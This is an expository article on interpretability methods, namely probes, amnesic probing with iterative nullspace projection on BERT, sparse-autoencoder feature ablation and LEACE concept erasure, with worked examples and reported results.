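# From amnesic probing to ablating sparse-autoencoder features: testing whether a model uses what can be decoded from it

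## Probes, ablations and dictionary features

Interpretability researchers can often work out a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, from the numbers inside a language model, but the model may not use that property to produce its output. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether it does by removing the property inside the network and measuring how the output changes. The early experiments erased whole linguistic categories, while many recent ones switch off individual features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal state into thousands or millions of smaller parts.

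### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from several hundred to several thousand in the models discussed here. A stack of layers changes these vectors step by step, and the last layer's vectors determine the predictions. The vector at one token after one layer is called an activation. It is a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $v$ in the same space. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction. If plural subjects reliably give a larger $v \cdot x$ than singular ones, the direction carries information about grammatical number.

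A probe finds such directions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations $h$ of one layer and trained a small classifier on them,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to fit a set of labelled examples. The network itself stays frozen, and Alain and Bengio compared the probe to a thermometer, which measures without interfering. In work on language the labels are often grammatical. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of "The cat meows for dinner", for which a part-of-speech probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

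High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can separate the labels at that layer, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to use that information. Alain and Bengio also probed a handwritten-digit recognition network before any training, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe's own ability to learn the task rather than from what the model's representations encode. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in part-of-speech tagging. If "cat" drew the tag for prepositions, every "cat" in the corpus counted as a preposition. A probe can solve such a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

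On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. The hidden layer therefore mostly added capacity to memorise, which is one reason later experiments favour linear probes. Even 71.2% is high for tags assigned at random from 45 possible values.

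*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that a control task that gives each word one random tag can be rather trivial and look nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control tasks drops substantially when the activations come from a randomly initialised model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Both objections concern how to grade a probe, and neither helps establish whether the model uses what the probe can find.

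A probe can accurately decode a real property that the model does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the models for tense on other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses (guessing gives 50%).

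Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, they scattered the letter *c* at random through half of the input strings. The letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance, so networks seem to encode a good deal of information that their task doesn't require.

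*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports the same result outside language models. Physical quantities could be reliably decoded from the activations, but removing them or writing in new values did not change the output of the part of the network that predicts direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation is

$$x = z\,v_1 + s\,v_2, \qquad v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0.6, 0.8),$$

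where $z$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $s$ is some unrelated quantity. The two directions overlap, since $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.6$. A linear probe can recover number perfectly with the direction $w = (1, -0.75)$, because $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot v_2 = 0$, which gives $w \cdot x = z$. Now let the next layer read only the second coordinate of $x$, which is $0.8s$. Number is fully readable, and the next layer's input does not depend on it at all.

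In the example, the probe detects number along $w$, but number enters the activation along $v_1$. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of image networks, makes the same distinction. It assigns every concept a decoding direction that detects it and an encoding direction along which one varies the concept to see how the prediction changes.

### The removal inference

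If a probe's accuracy cannot show that a model uses a property, an intervention might. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stated the idea behind all the later tests in *Amnesic Probing*: if a model uses a property $Z$ for a task $T$, then removing $Z$ from its activations should hurt its performance on $T$. If removal makes little or no difference, $Z$ was not an important part of how the model does $T$. They applied this to BERT, a model that fills in missing words, by erasing properties such as part of speech and then letting the model complete its prediction.

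Taken strictly, the conditional supports only the negative conclusion, that a property whose removal does no harm was not in use. Researchers usually want the positive one, that damage reveals use, and for that they have to rule out other causes of the damage. The inference in both directions rests on three assumptions:

1. The edit removes $Z$ fully.
2. The edit removes nothing else.
3. The edited activation is one that the rest of the model can process normally.

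These are the standard for judging every experiment that follows.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) named the first two assumptions intervention completeness, which is how fully an edit removes or changes the targeted property, and intervention selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang had used "selectivity" for the gap between real and control accuracy, a different quantity.) There is a trade-off between the two. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but leaves $Z$ intact, while erasing the whole activation removes $Z$ along with everything else. Incomplete removal can hide real use, because the model may still rely on what is left of $Z$. Poor selectivity tends to produce the opposite mistake, in which the experimenter attributes damage to the loss of $Z$ when losing something else caused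 it.

In the two-dimensional example, the obvious way to erase number, deleting the component of $x$ along the probe's direction $w$, fails on both counts. With $s = 1$, the next layer receives 0.8 before the edit whether the subject is singular or plural. After the edit, it receives 1.28 for a plural and 0.32 for a singular. The edit has made the layer's input depend on number, so an experimenter who saw the output change would wrongly conclude that the layer had been using number before the edit. The edit also fails to remove number, since what remains of the activation is proportional to $s + 0.6z$. Subtracting $z\,v_1$ instead removes number entirely and leaves the next layer's input at 0.8.

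The third assumption, that the edited state is realistic for the model, long got less attention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that researchers who run such experiments rely on this assumption, often without checking it. Their simplest proof uses natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of the point at its top edge gives a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its normal range.

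An edit can move an activation $h$ outside its natural range without causing harm. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's result is the same. Grant and colleagues call an edit pernicious if it activates a pathway the model does not use on natural inputs. The output may then change, even exactly as hypothesized, for a reason unrelated to the model's usual computation.

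Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which edits relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Distance from the natural activations, measured at the point of the edit, was a poor way to detect edits that relied on these pathways. On a pronoun-gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying edits that succeeded through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. These edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

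In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units firing outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% for one kind of edit, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept out of the directions that normally carry the answer. I think the risk is real but uneven, though their check largely misses pathways whose units each stay within range.

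### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation disables part of a network by replacing its value with another. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They distinguish damage from deletion, which removes what the original value conveyed about the input, from damage from spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or as unlike anything in training. Any constant deletes everything the component conveyed about the input, so differences between constants can only come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore searched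 for the constant that did the least damage.

The test case was GPT-2-small completing sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives an apple to someone. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. These figures bear on the third assumption.

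### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes need labels, so a researcher must decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who ablated such features to test an explanation of subject–verb agreement, it rewrites an activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

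Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in this activation. A feature is the direction together with its amount. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and the SAE error $\epsilon(x)$ is what the reconstruction leaves out.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i(x)$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The only target is the activations, with no labels for properties such as nouns, tense or truth, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, largely from the texts on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token.

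Because the dictionary is learned without labels, nothing guarantees that it contains one feature for the property of interest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Information about the property can also remain in the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues put the error at 1–15% of the variance in the small model they studied, while Templeton and colleagues report only that their reconstructions explained at least 65%. Switching off "the feature for $Z$" may therefore leave information about $Z$ in other features or in the error.

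Clamping fixes a feature's amount at a chosen value $c$ and leaves the other features and the error as they were:

$$\tilde{x} = x + (c - f_i(x))\,v_i.$$

Setting $c = 0$ is zero ablation of the feature, and setting $c$ to the feature's average is mean ablation. Zero is a more natural value for a sparse feature than for a whole component, since the feature is inactive on most inputs. But $c$ can also be negative, which the SAE itself never outputs, or far above any value seen in the data. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

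They found that clamping a feature typically had interesting effects only at values outside its observed range, and that extreme values, around a hundred times the observed maximum, typically produced nonsense such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that large values are needed because a feature normally appears together with related ones, and clamping changes it alone. If so, the resulting activation is unusual in its combination of features as well as in the size of one of them.

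Even when directions are learned without labels, a model may not use the ones that encode a property. Researchers can, however, count how many features are both readable and used. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked the features of one SAE by their alignment with a probe for truth, and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

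## Removing part of speech from BERT

Elazar and colleagues needed to erase a property from BERT's activations without retraining BERT, since a retrained network would no longer be the one they wanted to explain. Three of them had just helped develop a method for this, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to keep automated decisions, such as those about hiring or loans, from depending on gender or race. The goal was to make such an attribute linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict it from the vectors better than by always guessing the most common label.

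### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP starts from a set of activations $x$ with $d$ numbers each. Every activation has a label, which is one of the $k$ values of the property. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with a $k \times d$ weight matrix $W$ to predict the label. The classifier scores the labels by computing $Wx$, so it uses only the part of $x$ that lies along the rows of $W$.
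2. Delete that part. The vectors $v$ with $Wv = 0$ form the nullspace of $W$, and a projection matrix $P$ moves every activation to the nearest point in it. Now $WPx = 0$ for every $x$, and the classifier is useless.
3. Go back to step 1 with $Px$ in place of $x$, and stop once a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

For a property with two values, $W$ is a single vector $w$. If $w$ has length one, the projection is

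$$P = I - ww^\top, \qquad Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of probes shows why one round may not be enough. There $x = z\,v_1 + s\,v_2$, with $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $z = +1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular subjects. Let the unrelated quantity $s$ also be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often and independently of $z$. The linear classifier that separates plural from singular with the widest margin has the direction $w = (0.8, -0.6)$, which gives

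$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Px = (s + 0.6z)\,(0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The projection moves a plural subject with $s = 1$ from $(1.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.96, 1.28)$, where $w \cdot Px = 0.768 - 0.768 = 0$. The first classifier now gives every activation a score of zero. But the activations all lie on one line, with the plurals at positions 1.6 and −0.4 and the singulars at 0.4 and −1.6, so a new classifier with its threshold at 1 gets three of the four cases right. INLP therefore runs a second round and deletes the only remaining direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, which removes $s$ along with number.

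When activations have hundreds of dimensions, the procedure can run for more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each round on a two-valued property deletes a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove at most $n$ dimensions. The second classifier trains on activations that have no component along $w_1$, the first classifier's direction. Gradient descent from zero on a convex loss builds the second classifier's weights by adding up multiples of those activations, so they have no component along $w_1$ either.

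They also bound the damage from a single round. The distance between two activations $x$ and $x'$ changes by at most $|w \cdot x - w \cdot x'|$, so two words with an equally strong male association stay as far apart as before. But the bound covers only one direction, and the damage can add up over many rounds. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, every round makes the activations shorter.

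The first test used GloVe word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words with the strongest male association, the 7,500 with the strongest female association and 7,500 neutral ones, and ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The perfect starting score was expected because they had labeled the words by measuring each one along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". After the projection, a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance. Only some nonlinear methods could therefore use the remaining information.

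Gender was also spread over many directions. Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. Deleting a direction and retraining is still a useful test of this kind of spread. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies it to word vectors to check whether the information that decides between "a" and "an" lies along one direction.

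The 85.0% matters for anyone who wants to use INLP to explain a network, because most of a network's layers are nonlinear and might use information that a linear classifier cannot. The problem is smaller at BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues describe the next step as a multiplication by the matrix of word embeddings, which turns the activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary. They ran their main experiments on the last layer because this multiplication is linear and so cannot use a property that is linearly guarded.

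### Six properties at the last layer

The model was BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time:

- coarse part of speech, with 12 tags such as noun and verb
- fine-grained part of speech, with 45 tags
- the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, with 41 values
- the named-entity label, which marks names of people, organisations and so on, with 19 values
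- whether a phrase starts at the word
- whether a phrase ends at the word

They trained the classifiers on 100,000 tokens and ran INLP until the last classifier scored within one percentage point of guessing. Then they had BERT predict each word from the projected activation.

They measured the effect in two ways. One is the share of words that BERT predicts correctly. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT's probabilities before the edit, $p$, and after it, $q$:

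$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\text{words } v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged, and it detects shifts in the probabilities even when BERT's first choice stays the same.

In the unmasked setting, the input contains the word BERT has to predict, so the task is easy and BERT gets about 94% right. Most probing studies use activations from this setting. In the masked setting, a blank replaces the word and BERT has to infer it from the context, as it mostly did in training. It then gets about 57% right. In the unmasked results below, all accuracies are in percent, and the starting accuracy differs slightly between properties because the labels came from two text collections.

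| Property | Directions removed | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
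| Phrase start | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Coarse part of speech provides the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by 4.5. The divergences were 3.21 and 0.36, respectively. The clearest negative result was for phrase boundaries, which a probe could decode about 25 points better than guessing. Erasing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on dependency labels, part of speech and named entities to predict words, but not on phrase boundaries at this point in the network.

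They also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure (rank correlation below 0.1 in magnitude, p = 0.871). This became the paper's best-known claim, but it rests on only six data points and on raw accuracy, which ranks the named-entity probe first even though it beats guessing by only 7.4 points. Ranking the probes by their gain over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the accuracy lost after erasure, though six points can't establish that figure either. Phrase boundaries remain a good counterexample to the idea that a model must use any property that can be decoded from it.

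In the masked setting, however, erasing phrase start and phrase end had a small effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random removal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Elazar co-wrote, that unchanged performance after amnesic probing does not establish that the information is unused, because redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour.

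### Removing random directions instead

Projecting out almost any directions makes a model worse. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed for each property and compared the damage. If deleting the random directions did at least as much harm, they counted the result as no evidence that BERT used the property.

For dependency labels, deleting the directions INLP found hurt BERT's word prediction only slightly more than deleting random ones. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%. Deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, which is about 82 of the 87 points lost with INLP. The divergences, 8.53 and 8.11, are also close. Elazar and colleagues list dependency information among the properties that matter for word prediction, but this experiment gives that conclusion little support.

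In the masked setting the test failed. INLP's count of removed directions for dependency labels reached 820, more than the activation has dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% and the divergence was 7.77 after both INLP and random removal. Elazar and colleagues note that the procedure had removed all the information. BERT presumably made the same prediction for every sentence, and that prediction was right 4.67% of the time.

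These numbers are large because each round on a property with more than two labels deletes one direction per label. Eighteen rounds on the 41 dependency labels delete 738 directions, while a round on a two-valued property such as phrase start deletes only one. This makes it hard to compare properties. In both settings, ranking the six properties by accuracy lost gives the same order as ranking them by directions removed. Elazar and colleagues knew this and declined to say that one property was more important than another. Later methods need far fewer directions. In a rerun of the part-of-speech test, *LEACE* (2023) reports removing 17 dimensions, where INLP removed 360.

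The results also vary between runs because INLP's random starting weights affect how many rounds it needs. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the INLP experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP for both dependency labels and fine part of speech.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation's variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction learned from labels accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the total variance, depending on the model, while random directions accounted for between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. Two edits can therefore delete the same number of directions but very different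 amounts of the activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own random control, which cannot separate the effect of deleting one particular direction from the effect of deleting any direction that the model measurably uses.

This objection applies to the 27.7-point gap between INLP and random removal for coarse part of speech, some of which may exist only because INLP's directions carry more variance. A fairer comparison would delete directions that carry as much variance but have no connection to the labels. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes two such comparisons for experiments that push activations along a direction. One draws random directions from within the eight along which activations vary most. The other rebuilds the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference,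 which is meant to break the link with the label and keep the rest of the construction the same.

Elazar and colleagues also tested Hewitt and Liang's control task, with its random tags, as a baseline. They argued that it does not suit amnesic probing, because erasing the directions that predict the tags erases word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. The damage from this baseline fell between the damage from random removal and the damage from removing the real properties.

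### Giving the labels back

INLP may also delete information that merely correlates with the property. A word's position in the sentence, for instance, correlates somewhat with its grammatical function. The random-direction control doesn't address this, so Elazar and colleagues added another control. After erasing a property, they attached the correct label to each activation as a vector of 32 numbers, froze the rest of BERT, and trained the label vectors and the output layer to predict words again. If BERT had lost only the erased property, its accuracy should recover.

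The extra training and explicit labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even on intact activations, so full recovery in the unmasked setting means about 97% or 98%. Coarse part of speech reached 97.26%, and named entities and both phrase boundaries came within about a point of that. Fine part of speech reached 92.68%, and dependency labels only 73.78%. In the masked setting, dependency labels recovered to 20.46%, far below the original 56.98%. Elazar and colleagues accept that INLP must have removed unrelated features along with the dependency labels, partly because it deleted so many directions.

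A full recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence than a failure to recover. In the masked setting, returning the coarse part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 66.49%, which is 9.5 points above the unedited model. The correct label gives the output layer the hidden word's part of speech with certainty, whereas BERT had to infer it from the context, and a probe could recover it from the intact activations only 84.40% of the time. The control therefore supplies better information than the edit removed, and the surplus can hide other losses. Elazar and colleagues similarly concede that the edit may have removed unrelated properties and that the label may let the model compensate for the damage.

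### Which words BERT got wrong

The best evidence that INLP removed something specific to part of speech is in BERT's errors. If BERT lost the distinction between word classes, its accuracy should fall most where the class nearly determines the word. English has only a few conjunctions, so knowing that a word is a conjunction helps predict it far more than knowing that it is a noun, which leaves thousands of candidates.

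Elazar and colleagues found that, in the masked setting, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy much more on conjunctions, determiners and particles than on nouns and verbs. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions, from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners, and from 96.40% to 18.74% on particles. It fell from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns and from 46.72% to 34.99% on verbs. After random removal, accuracy was 72.94% on conjunctions and 83.53% on determiners.

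After the edit, BERT's wrong predictions were often the wrong part of speech. *Amnesic Probing* gives examples from sentences inspected by hand, in which "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". An automatic tagger was then run on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It tagged 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the edit and 3,982 after it.

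They also erased single distinctions, such as determiners versus everything else, using 60 rounds for each. The drop was 5.94 points for determiners, 3.86 for punctuation and 3.58 for adpositions (words like "of" and "in"), but only 1.38 for verbs and 1.19 for nouns. Random removal never caused a drop of more than 0.92 points. Because every edit used the same number of rounds on a two-way distinction, unequal numbers of directions don't distort the comparison.

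I would put more weight on these error patterns than on the overall accuracy figures, since there is no obvious reason why general damage to the activations would turn conjunctions into verbs. But the patterns don't completely isolate the effect of part of speech. Barez and colleagues mention that a part-of-speech probe might detect word frequency instead, and conjunctions and determiners are among the most frequent words in English. An edit that removed frequency information might therefore produce some of the same errors.

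### Erasing a property in an earlier layer

In all these experiments, Elazar and colleagues edited the last layer. They also ran INLP on the activations of each earlier layer, let the remaining layers process the result, and trained new probes on every later layer. They left dependency labels and fine part of speech out of the earlier-layer experiments because removing them would have used up too many dimensions.

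Probes could often decode the property from later layers after it had been removed from an earlier one. In the unmasked setting, removing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 points. Removing it in the upper part of the network lowered accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points. The masked setting showed the opposite trend. After coarse part of speech was removed from the second layer, probes on all later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.76% for guessing.

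This could happen in at least two ways. INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can find, and a later nonlinear layer can make what remains linearly decodable again, much as the small network recovered gender from the GloVe vectors. In the unmasked setting, the activation may also still identify the word itself, which usually reveals its part of speech. The difference between the settings fits this second explanation, because the model isn't given the word at a masked position.

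If BERT's predictions survive the removal of part of speech from layer 4, the model may not need the property, or later layers may have rebuilt it. Erasing part of speech from every layer would prevent rebuilding, but *LEACE* reports that INLP does so much collateral damage when used this way that the model's output becomes gibberish.

The effect on word prediction also depended on the layer. In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech caused the largest drop, 40.99 points, at layer 11, although probes could decode the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Earlier probing work had placed part of speech in BERT's lower layers. In the masked setting, the drop peaked around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Erasing phrase boundaries had little effect at the end of the network and the largest effect in the middle, at layers 5 to 7. This agrees with Elazar and colleagues' suggestion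 that BERT processes phrase boundaries before the last layer, though the drops were small.

Some results do not fit the idea that erasure simply removes a property. In the unmasked setting, erasing each of the properties Elazar and colleagues tested improved word prediction at some layers. Probes on later layers also occasionally scored higher after an erasure than before. Elazar and colleagues took the higher probe scores as a sign that their classifiers rely partly on features that happen to correlate with the labels. They therefore described what INLP removes as only an approximation of the intended property, and advised caution about interpreting the results causally.

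## Repeating the BERT experiment with smaller edits

Methods newer than INLP can remove a property so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, and they delete no more directions than the property has values. When researchers repeated amnesic probing with these methods, the measured effects were much smaller, and a different property seemed to matter most.

### Deleting fewer directions

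Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game between two players. One player picks a projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions, and the other picks the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier that reads the projected activations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right).$$

Here $y_n$ is the label of activation $x_n$ and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The weights minimise the loss and the projection maximises it. The search is difficult because projections of a fixed rank do not form a convex set. The algorithm, R-LACE, therefore also allows weighted averages of projections, and it alternates gradient steps between the weights and the projection.

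INLP solves only the classifier's half of this game, then deletes the direction the classifier found. Ravfogel and colleagues use linear regression to show why this removes more than necessary. If the rows of $X$ are the centred activations and $y$ holds the labels, the best direction for reading the label is $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, but the direction to delete is $X^\top y$, the covariance between activations and label. In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, these are the probe's direction $w = (1, -0.75)$ and the direction $v_1 = (1, 0)$ along which number enters the activation. Deleting $v_1$ removes all linear information about number in one step.

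On GloVe word vectors, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50% by deleting a single direction. INLP had not reduced it to chance after deleting 20 directions.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed a simpler edit that needs no classifier. For a property with two values, mean projection computes the average activation for each value and removes the direction between the two averages. A property with more values needs one fewer direction than it has values. INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, depends mostly on activations near the boundary between the classes, while mean projection uses all of them. On GloVe, mean projection needed one projection where INLP needed 10 to 15. But a few extreme activations can pull an average away from the rest of its class.

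Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tested INLP's extra rounds, which had much the same effect as deleting random directions. Similarities between word vectors correlated with human judgements at 0.489 after INLP and 0.373 after mean projection alone, but adding some random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement.

### When a property is linearly guarded

*LEACE* explains why mean projection works. Let $p_i$ be the share of activations with label $i$, let $\mu_i$ be their mean, and let $\mu$ be the mean of all activations. Write the label as a vector $Z$ with a 1 in the position of the correct value and 0 elsewhere. The following three conditions are equivalent:

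1. No linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
2. Every class has the same mean, so $\mu_i = \mu$ for all $i$.
3. Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every coordinate of $Z$.

Equal means imply the first condition. If the loss is convex, a linear classifier $b + Wx$ has an average loss on the activations with label $i$ that is at least the loss of its average prediction for them. That average prediction is $b + W\mu_i$. If all the means equal $\mu$, it is $b + W\mu$ for every class, so the classifier does no better than the constant guess $b + W\mu$.

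The converse follows from the cross-entropy loss. The best constant guess gives label $i$ probability $p_i$. At that guess, where $W = 0$, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the $i$-th row of $W$ is $p_i(\mu - \mu_i)$. If no linear classifier can improve on the guess, this gradient must be zero, so $\mu_i = \mu$. The third condition is equivalent to the second because the covariance between the activation and the $i$-th coordinate of $Z$ is $p_i(\mu_i - \mu)$.

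The theorem is about loss, so a classifier can still be more accurate than guessing. Suppose four plural subjects lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four singular ones at −1, −1, −1 and 3. The outliers at −3 and 3 bring both means to zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies the other six subjects correctly.

### The smallest affine edit

An affine edit replaces $x$ with $Px + b$. This changes $\Sigma_{XZ}$, the matrix of covariances between activation and label, to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. The property is therefore linearly guarded exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including $P = 0$, which erases everything. Of the edits that meet this condition, LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change $\mathbb{E}\,\|Px + b - x\|^2$.

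Let $\Sigma_{XX}$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $A = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ (a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse if the activations don't vary in some direction). Let $\Pi$ be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $A\Sigma_{XZ}$. Then

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - A^{-1}\,\Pi\,A\,(x - \mu).$$

Reading the formula from right to left:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by $A$. Every direction now has variance one, and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
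2. **Project.** Keep only the part that lies along the directions that covary with the property.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by $A^{-1}$ to return that part to the original coordinates, and subtract it from $x$.

Consider two coordinates with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8. Only the first covaries with $Z$, which here is a single number, and the covariance is 0.2:

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

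An orthogonal projection deletes the first coordinate and gives $(0, x_2)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 1.

For LEACE, the whitening matrix is approximately

$$A = 0.745\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $A\Sigma_{XZ}$ points along $(2, -1)$. The whitened activation extends $(x_1 - 0.8x_2)/0.6$ along that direction. Unwhitening turns this part into $(x_1 - 0.8x_2,\ 0)$, and subtracting it from $x$ leaves

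$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = (0.8\,x_2,\ x_2).$$

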